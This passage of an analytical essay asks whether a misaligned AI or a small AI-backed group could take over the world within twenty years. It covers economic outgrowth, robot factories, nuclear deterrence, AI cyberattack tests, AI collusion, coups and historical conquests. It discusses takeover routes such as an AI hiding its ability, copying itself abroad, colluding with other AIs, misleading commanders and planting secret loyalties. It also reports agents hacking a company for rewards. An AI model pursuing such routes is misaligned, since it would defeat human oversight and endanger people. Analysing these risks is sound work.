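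The last objection is that members of the leading group might not trust one another. Imagine 100 people who each control 1 percent of the economy. If 51 of them join and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join in the first place. But a shared ideology could hold the group together, and a country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

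Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### Would a lead of six months be enough?

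Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson is too cautious. He argued in reply that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, six months would bring as much progress as 50 years at the old pace, and a country with technology 50 years ahead would have little to fear from anyone.

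He thinks a single company might manage it too. It would sell software, medicines and films, and use the cash to buy raw materials and hire workers to build a robot industry that could expand by itself. Once the industry was large enough, the company would no longer need cash or customers.

Davidson answered that existing companies would have considerable bargaining power. Some of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection, so an AI couldn't easily steal it. If the leader offered a poor deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. He thought Kokotajlo's case was strongest if the leader could keep everyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for instance by sabotage.

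The argument depends on whether factories speed up as much as research does. An AI might do 50 years of thinking about robot design in six months, but a factory's foundation would still take weeks to pour and harden, and a thousand hours of testing on a prototype would still take six weeks. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. He put the chance at more than 5 percent but less than 50 percent that it could go from research to working nanotechnology in under three months.

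Current leads are also shorter than six months, at least by one measure. Andon Labs reports that Chinese models are about 111 days behind Western ones on *Vending-Bench 2*.

Forethought's essay gives a rough calculation for a single company. Suppose that it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, and then has nine more months before a rival catches up. To overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month:

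$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson himself estimated at the time that, soon after AI could do all human work, capital would take about a year to double. He therefore thought a company was unlikely to succeed, though he still found success surprisingly plausible. He later added that success was more likely than he had thought, because by then AI might have improved itself well beyond human level.

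By doubling its capital every year, the company would catch up with the rest of the world in about nine years if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow, and in about 13 if that capital doubled every three years. Both are within twenty years. But if others could copy its robots and also double their capital every year, the company would never catch up.

### If the leader were an AI

An AI that ran factories would have no laws or army of its own to protect them, as a country does, because the factories would be on some government's territory and belong to people or companies. The AI would need the owners' continued consent to expand them, and a government that saw one firm's industrial output overtaking its own would have strong reasons to step in. An AI that openly tried to outgrow the world would therefore give its opponents years of warning.

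However, an AI would avoid some of the problems Davidson describes. American companies would spread technology because they compete for customers, but AI copies that shared a goal would have no reason to undercut each other. An AI also wouldn't mind making Americans or anyone else poorer to keep its lead.

An AI could also control what people learned from it. When Japan copied foreign car makers, its engineers learned how to build cars. If an AI designed a German company's robots and ran the factory that made them, the company's engineers might understand neither the robots nor the factory. The company would own excellent robots but depend on the AI to repair and improve them. An AI in this position in many countries would gain from growth in all of them, so its gains wouldn't depend much on which country was ahead.

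For this to work, copies of one misaligned AI, or several AIs with compatible aims, would have to win most of the market. At the moment customers can choose between several companies' models, and AIs from different companies do not cooperate very reliably. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three competing AIs began to coordinate their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. (They had instructions to make money for themselves, so AIs with more in common might keep their agreements.)

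### Robots that build robots

The fastest scenarios rely on an "industrial explosion." At first, AIs would direct human workers and design better machines for them to use. Later, robots would replace the workers, including those who build robots. Each robot could then help build more robots, so their number would grow exponentially until some resource ran out.

Companies have only just begun to build the kind of robot that this would need. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, but most of these are arms fixed to the floor that repeat a few movements. The market researcher Omdia estimates that makers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 13 million after ten years, far fewer than the world's factory workers, and almost 14 billion after twenty, more than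 the number of people. If it doubled every two years instead, it would take the full twenty years to reach 13 million.

Robots would also have to make nearly everything that goes into a robot. Suppose they could do all the work except making one type of bearing, and human factories could make enough of these bearings for 10 million robots a year. The number of robots would then grow by at most 10 million a year, no matter how many there already were. An AI could design a robot without that bearing, but a modern robot has thousands of parts, and the chips alone need some of the most complicated factories in the world.

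Energy also limits how fast a robot economy could grow. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, depending on its type and the amount of sunshine. If all of that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels would double about every eight months. An economy running on today's panels therefore could not double every month, even if its robots needed no energy. One company could grow faster for a while by buying power from others, but not once it was using a large share of the world's supply. Better panels or fusion reactors would raise the limit. There is enough sunlight for a much bigger economy, so energy limits the speed of growth much more than the economy's final size.

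### Memory chips and local voters

A robot economy would need many chips, and AI data centres already compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips. An AI company with enough money could outbid those makers without using force, much as the tractor displaced the horse in Mohseni's example.

Outbidding other customers for chips soon stops working, though. If AI companies were already buying half of the world's memory chips, buying the other half would only double their supply. Further growth would require new chip factories, which take years to build and equip. An AI might shorten that time by planning better, but it would still have to compete with everyone else for builders and specialised machines.

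Local opposition can also slow or stop the construction of new data centres. Residents who worry about electricity bills, water use or noise can object to a building permit or, where local law allows it, vote for limits on construction.

Local votes are a weak defence against a takeover, since a company blocked in one town can build in another town or country. But voters could obstruct an AI without knowing anything about its aims. Factories, mines and power stations for a robot economy would take up far more land than data centres do and annoy many more neighbours. To grow fast enough to dominate, an AI would have to overrule these people, pay them off or build where nobody lived.

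### What economists expect

As Forethought's essay acknowledges, most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, even if it can do everything that people can. Some have much more modest systems in mind. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American productivity in ten years. He took 20 percent of tasks to be open to AI, assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, and put the average saving at about 14 percent of the cost of each task. Multiplying the three gives

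0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

which is a total gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other estimates into the same formula later that year, and their median result was about 0.7 percentage points *every year*, ten times as much. So the method doesn't settle the matter even for ordinary AI. It also says little about a von Neumann-level AI, which could do far more than 20 percent of tasks and might invent new products instead of just making old ones more cheaply.

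A better reason for doubt is that growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to speed up. Suppose that building a house takes 500 hours of planning and then 500 hours of physical work. An AI that planned ten times as fast would cut the total from 1,000 hours to 550. One that planned instantly would cut it to 500, which would only double the number of houses built in a given time. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve. Electricity and computers each transformed many jobs, yet average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century.

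Davidson would reply that robots can do the physical work too, and this is the main disagreement between the two sides. If a few essential tasks still need people for decades, because robots can't do them or aren't legally allowed to, the economists will probably be right. But the past century is a poor guide if robots can eventually do every task, including making robots, because no earlier technology could produce its own workers.

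The difference is large enough to decide whether this route to power exists. Suppose AI helped the United States grow by 5 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by recent standards, while the rest of the world grew by 2 percent. After twenty years, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 37 percent. An AI that secretly controlled every American company would be very rich, but others would still control nearly two-thirds of the world's economy.

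## Could an AI prevail against armed states and rivals that have AI too?

An AI that controlled a third of the world's economy would still have to deal with whoever controlled the rest, including states with armies. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them.

### Why nuclear states are hard to defeat

A weak country can deter a strong one, even if it couldn't win a war, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. Nuclear states therefore keep some of their weapons hidden or moving, and an attacker would have to stop nearly all of them at once.

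Suppose a country has 500 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, and missile defences stop 90 percent of the remaining 25. Two or three would get through. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 25, the defences would need a 99.96 percent chance of stopping each one, and nobody could test them under real conditions beforehand. An AI that wanted to rule the world by force might have to disarm all nine nuclear-armed countries. If it had a 90 percent chance of disarming each one, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 39 percent chance of disarming them all.

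In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its enemies by non-nuclear means, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A "strategic monopoly" would make even those weapons useless and leave every other country at one state's mercy. To create such a monopoly, AI would have to make hidden forces easy to find, make defences almost perfect, or confuse the other side's commanders so badly that they couldn't respond.

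Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would give a decisive advantage "even against nuclear deterrents", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Fearon, whose theory of war Goldstein applied to AI, disagrees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Only a few of a state's weapons need to survive an attack, which favours Fearon's view, but a state can't counter a breakthrough it doesn't know about.

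Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of losing these weapons could make states quick to use them in a crisis. That would harm both people and any AI that still needed their power stations and chip factories.

An AI might do better to get control of weapons without fighting for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how governments could hand over their defence to AI in small, sensible steps, because a force without AI would lose to one with it. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and mention the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. An AI that only analysed warnings for human commanders could also mislead them. But to neutralise every nuclear state this way, it would have to win the trust of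 nine governments, several of which would probably refuse to use a foreign AI for such work.

### Attacking a rival's AI project first

A government that feared a rival's AI could try to stop the project before it succeeded. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered similar action to cripple China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every state expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt at a strategic monopoly, none would make a serious attempt. Sabotage could start with spying and quiet interference, like the Stuxnet program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. It could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state could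 try to protect its project by building underground, but this would take three to five times as long, and its rivals could interfere during construction.

They argue that this situation already exists, but that keeping it stable would take work. They want states to agree in advance on which acts would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war, and to build data centres far from cities.

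Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would stop a rival's superintelligence project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and cyberattacks might not stop a well-protected project. Bombing might, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either one starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to avoid permanent defeat.

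*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that MAIM works only if a project's security is good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments see what is happening and interfere. This may be the case while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but it could change if better algorithms allowed much smaller projects.

MAIM is also meant to deter states, but a misaligned AI might not care what happened to the state that built it. If the AI hid its ability, rival governments wouldn't know when to act. If it had already copied itself to computers abroad, they could destroy its original data centre without stopping it. MAIM helps mainly by slowing the projects that might produce such an AI.

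Fear of a rival can also have the opposite effect. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought a greater than three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

### What AI can do to a hardened network

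Of all forms of force, cyberattacks offer the most direct evidence, because AI can already carry them out. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest test so far. The test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), used a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the network's research section without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

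AISI gave the models only a goal. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Progress has been fast. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

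The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No people or AIs were watching the network for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the simulated company lacked two things that attackers often find useful, real users and the old, half-forgotten systems found on most networks.

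Human defenders would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA sent its own attackers against two organisations at once, one that provided government services and one that ran water systems. At one, staff noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them. The attackers reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations.

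The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model can reach that threshold by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

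Outside the laboratory, the effects have been more modest so far. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned at the time that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but those attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

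All this is good evidence that an AI could break into many ordinary organisations and steal money, secrets or computing power, but much weaker evidence that it could disable a state. Armed forces keep some of their most important systems off the internet and train to carry on when communications fail. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, but the army fought on. An AI would gain more from staying hidden in a state's networks for years than from switching them off, since people usually repair what they know is broken.

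### RAND's study of extinction

An AI that only wanted to get rid of people wouldn't have to govern them or capture anything from them. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

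They concluded that even if an AI fired every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the researchers couldn't rule out extinction from engineered diseases or from deliberate, extreme warming. Both would be immensely difficult, because some communities would isolate themselves from a disease, and warming on that scale would require a large industrial effort that went undetected until it was too late to stop.

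Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, and thinks that the attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet within twenty years. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would also shut itself down, unless robots could already do their work.

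*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI wouldn't need to hurry. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors, or order some people to kill others. This is a fair criticism of a study about extinction, but it doesn't help to show that an AI could win, because it assumes that the AI has already taken control.

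### Humans with AI tools

People defending themselves against an AI would have AI too, so Barak and Edelman compare an AI that makes long-term plans with humans who use other AIs for short-term work, such as finding flaws in software. They think it is a mistake to compare an AI with unaided humans.

To illustrate this, they imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy, as they believe, the second company has hardly any advantage, because both have equally good engineers. They also suggest that people could use AI to write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. This would make hacking much harder, though it wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

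Grace similarly doubts that AIs with goals of their own would be vastly more capable than people working with AIs that have none. The main disadvantage of keeping people involved is delay. Suppose an attacking AI and a defending AI find the same flaw at the same time, and the defending AI writes a fix in minutes. If people take a day to test and approve the fix, the attacker has a day to use the flaw. People could let the AI install its fixes without asking, but then they would have to trust it.

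### Would the AIs side with one another?

In Barak and Edelman's argument, the AIs that help people can't conspire because they have no long-term goals. But companies increasingly sell AIs that work on long projects, and people may well use the same models for defence. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, accepts that a balance of power among the owners of AI is a reasonable answer to many frightening scenarios. He thinks it fails if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together. It would then matter little how evenly companies and governments shared the AIs, because the outcome would depend on the strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the humans.

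He compares the AIs to a population before a revolution. People who hate their government mostly avoid small uprisings that would obviously fail, and wait until enough of them can rise together. We might see a few warning signs, such as isolated AIs causing trouble, but he doubts they would make the whole world stop using AI.

Such an alliance would have to overcome several difficulties. Two AIs with different aims would become rivals as soon as they had defeated humanity, and the stronger could then break any promise it had made to the weaker. Each would have to work out what the other really wanted, although people with full access to both still find this hard. They would also have to plan without leaving messages that people or other AIs could find. And people could offer a reward to any AI that exposed the plan. (AIs might solve some of these problems in ways that people can't, for instance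 by jointly building a successor that served both their aims.)

Suppose that each of five separately trained AIs has a 90 percent chance of joining the conspiracy and keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, there is a 59 percent chance that none gives it away. With twenty, the chance falls to 12 percent. But twenty copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, so the chance would stay near 90 percent. Collusion is therefore much more plausible if people use one model for most work, including watching for misbehaviour.

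The evidence on whether AIs would collude is mixed. In the vending simulation described earlier, one AI proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Rendall and colleagues cite a more serious incident in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to earn rewards. But these agents came from one company, so the incident provides little evidence of whether rival companies' AIs would help one another.

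AIs might also go easy on one another without planning to. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models rated their own writing higher than other writing that people considered equally good. In Anthropic's shop, the AI manager usually approved the lenient treatment it was supposed to prevent. These results don't show loyalty to other AIs, but they suggest that a model is a poor guard for copies of itself and that people would be safer with guards from several developers.

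### How much is a lead of a few months worth?

If the AIs don't side with one another, the outcome depends a good deal on how long the most advanced AI stays ahead of its nearest rival. A misaligned AI would have to win, or at least become impossible to remove, before people had an equally capable AI they could trust.

Leads have been short so far. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and a more recent figure from *Vending-Bench 2* puts the gap at 111 days. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 cyber tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but that was before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a sudden improvement, so the gap may have widened again.

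The gap between the leading American companies is harder to express in months, because the order changes from test to test. An Anthropic model was the first to complete AISI's easier network. An OpenAI model was the first to complete the harder one, but AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on it. On the business tests, GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the simulation, but Claude Fable 5.2 sold the most in the real world. Public tests also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lead could be longer than it looks.

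As Kokotajlo argued, a short lead matters more if AI makes research much faster. The table uses the fastest case from the earlier example of AIs building better AIs, in which each generation takes less time than the last. It adds a rival that follows the same path four months behind.

| Generation | Months needed to build it | Size of a four-month lead, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0.3 |
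| Second | 9 | 0.4 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 1.1 |

Amadori and colleagues describe the view that, once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. In this example, the gap in ability keeps growing, but the rival never falls more than four months behind. If the leader stopped improving, the rival would catch up four months later. If the leader only slowed down, the rival would stay four months behind, but the gap in ability would shrink.

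To make its lead permanent, the leader would therefore have to keep accelerating or use its advantage to hold the others back. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Anthropic also once predicted in an investor presentation that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It is too early to judge that prediction, but in December 2026 the leaders' rivals are only months behind.

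Rendall and colleagues mention the argument that spying would make any lead short-lived. If a rival could steal the leader's model, it could make up the four months in a day. But the stolen model might be misaligned, in which case the rival would still have to solve the alignment problem.

The leader also needs time to turn better ideas into power. In four months, it could write a lot of software but probably couldn't build the weapons and defences needed to disarm nine nuclear states. A four-month lead would be decisive only if the leader could win with existing computers and equipment, or could delay its rivals for years. A misaligned AI would have less freedom than a state to do either, because it would first have to get around the company that ran it. Still, that company might be too worried about losing its lead to spend four months checking whether its AI was safe.

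### When a few people use obedient AI

A small group might be able to take power with an AI's help even if the AI never rebelled. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing a country, the need for other people's cooperation. If AIs and robots could do the work of soldiers and officials, it would matter much less if people refused to help.

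Suppose that a conventional plot needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AIs do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 percent. (Real plots have succeeded despite some refusals, because the leaders told most of their soldiers nothing until the last moment, so the calculation exaggerates the difference.)

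Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most worried about three situations. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train models to have a secret loyalty, which could remain after the government bought the models for its army. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and designing weapons, while everyone else had only weaker models. The third situation again depends on lead time.

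Such a group would have a much easier start than an AI acting alone. A president already has legal authority, and a company's chief executive has money, buildings and access to the best models. Their orders would look normal until late in the attempt. An AI's makers try to keep it from having dangerous aims, but people with a strong desire for power are common, and some of them already run countries. The group would therefore need only a capable and obedient AI, whereas an AI could win power for itself only if it had the wrong aims and its makers failed to notice or correct them.

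But the new rulers of one country would still be far from controlling the world. They would face other nuclear states, whose leaders would have strong reasons to unite against them. They might try to outgrow those states, as in Davidson's model, but that would take years. They would also have to keep control at home, and Amadori and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable.

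If the rulers used obedient AI, people would have won, even if the result was a disaster for everyone else. But a coup could also make things easier for a misaligned AI. A democracy with a human army has thousands of people who can notice something wrong and refuse to take part. A ruler who had replaced them with copies of one model would have only a few people left to check it. If the model had only pretended to obey, it would already command the army. An AI that helped to train the army's models could also make them secretly loyal to itself, just as a dishonest employee could make them loyal to the company's chief executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to inspect models for hidden loyalties before governments rely on them, which could reveal either kind of loyalty.

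## Is ten or twenty years enough time?

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so history can't show how long an AI would need to gain control of it. But small groups have sometimes conquered much larger populations within a few years.

### Three fast conquests

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses three such conquests to argue against a model of military takeover that he considers simplistic. In that model, anyone who wants to take over the world must either start with more power than everyone else combined or grow faster than everyone else for a while.

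| Conqueror | Force at the start | Time taken | Disease | Local allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 soldiers and 16 horses | 1519–1521 | Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 | Tens of thousands of soldiers, many from Tlaxcala |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback | 1532–1533 | An epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, which led to a civil war | One side in the civil war, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered |
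| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 soldiers, with warships | 1507–1515 | No help to him | Local soldiers and informants |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. The Aztecs drove him out the next summer and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with an army that was about 98 percent native and took the city after a siege of about three months. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in one afternoon, with an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Albuquerque seized ports such as Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, rather than trying to conquer India, so that Portugal could control the trade passing through them.

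Kokotajlo thinks that modest advantages in technology and strategy allowed these men to defeat opponents with far greater resources. They had steel armour, horses or ships with heavy guns. They also knew more about conquest than their opponents did. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example, whereas Atahualpa had probably never heard of Cortés.

Many people would credit disease instead. Kokotajlo accepts that disease contributed in the Americas, but argues that it can't have been essential because it didn't help Albuquerque. This is only partly convincing, because Albuquerque took harbours that his ships could defend and left the large inland states alone. His success therefore doesn't show that Cortés could have conquered Mexico without smallpox.

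Historians have other objections. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the familiar story gives a few Spaniards credit for what was largely a war among native peoples. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to want Tenochtitlan destroyed. Restall also argues that the conquests took longer than the usual dates suggest. An Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. Much of the evidence comes from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the conquered people.

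These objections make the conquistadors look less brilliant, but the precedent is no less worrying. If Cortés won mainly because his enemies' neighbours did most of the fighting, an AI might win similarly by helping some people against others until they all depended on it. The Tlaxcalans received privileges for helping Cortés, but they still became subjects of Spain.

The scale of the conquests is a better reason for doubt. By rough estimates, the Aztec and Inca empires together held 4 percent of the world's people. The economic historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans had conquered 84 percent of the world's land by 1914, but doing so took many rival states more than four centuries. Spain also kept sending Cortés and Pizarro ships, horses and men.

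### Rapid rises and forgotten failures

Napoleon's rise took 19 years. In 1793 he was a 24-year-old artillery captain. Six years later he ruled France, and by 1812 his empire had about 44 million inhabitants, around 4 percent of humanity, while allies and client states covered most of the rest of continental Europe. He lost it all within about two years because the other powers united against him.

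John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within ten years it was refining about 90 percent of America's oil. Its share of general economic power was always far smaller, since its profits were less than 1 percent of the American economy. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke it up. The company had no way to resist, which supports Christiano's view that governments can take wealth more easily than its owners can use it to gain control of governments.

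AI companies are growing faster than Standard Oil did. According to Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached the range of $10 billion. That was about 0.01 percent of world output. Four more years at that rate would bring it to $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces now, so the rate will have to fall. But if such growth could continue for even a few years, a company's small starting share would give others little protection.

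All of these people are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had once sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. If thirty adventurers each had a 10 percent chance of conquering an empire, we should expect about three successes, and a list of the three would make conquest look easy. So Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force can win quickly, but they can't show how often. (If many AIs tried, however, even rare success would matter, because one irreversible success is enough.)

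### Three years in *AI 2027*

No historical conqueror could copy himself or design a smarter successor, so some writers have tried to work out how an AI takeover might go. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In one, people slow AI development and keep control of it. The table shows the other, in which they race against China.

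| Step | Time in the story | What makes it fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over more and more coding, until it surpasses the best programmers | Early 2026 to March 2027 | AI improves quickly and helps with its own development |
| AIs design better AIs, ending in superintelligence | March to December 2027 | Research speeds up enormously without a similar increase in computing power |
| AIs direct the building of a robot economy | 2028 to early 2030 | The American and Chinese governments give AI land and authority because they fear each other |
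| The two countries' AIs secretly agree on a joint successor | During the same period | AIs with different aims can make a bargain that holds |
| The successor kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases | Mid-2030 | Robots no longer need human help, and people's defences fail |

The takeover comes a little over three years after AI surpasses the best programmers. The second step contributes most to this speed, because it takes AIs from being very good programmers to superintelligence in nine months. Without it, the AIs would be less able to design robots so quickly or fool two governments at once.

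In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, but it gives people specific claims to examine.

Lifland also says the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. His own forecast was later, and both men have revised their forecasts several times since. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. They define full automation as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. They had estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the story, and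 later in the year they raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

These medians come with great uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2195.

Most of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, which matters little here because the twenty years are counted from its arrival. One later revision does affect how long a takeover would take. The forecasters had forgotten that a company must retrain a model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. When they allowed for this, they found very fast progress to superintelligence less likely. But even if everything after March 2027 happened at a quarter of the speed in the story, the takeover would take about 13 years, which is still within the twenty.

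### What critics say about the scenario

The blogger titotal, who tested Stockfish's handicaps, published a long criticism of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* in June 2025. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes four and a half months, then all the later doublings, however many there are, fit into less than four years:

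4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The model therefore predicts AI that can do tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. titotal thought the evidence for such a curve was far too weak. This is a serious objection, although AI has since improved at coding quickly enough that the story's first steps look less far-fetched than they did.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the fast progress for the sake of argument but questioned the ending. By 2030 the story's AIs can do astonishing things with biology, yet people are nearly as vulnerable to a new disease as they are today. He expects the same technology would also give people better air filters and faster ways to detect and treat infections. But people in the story rely on the hostile AI to design their defences, so his objection is strongest if they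 have other AIs they can trust.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this timescale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations have to learn how to use it and are rightly cautious where mistakes could kill people. Hospitals and power companies do adopt new technology slowly, but governments that feared losing a war might not wait. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years.

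### A takeover that starts in one night

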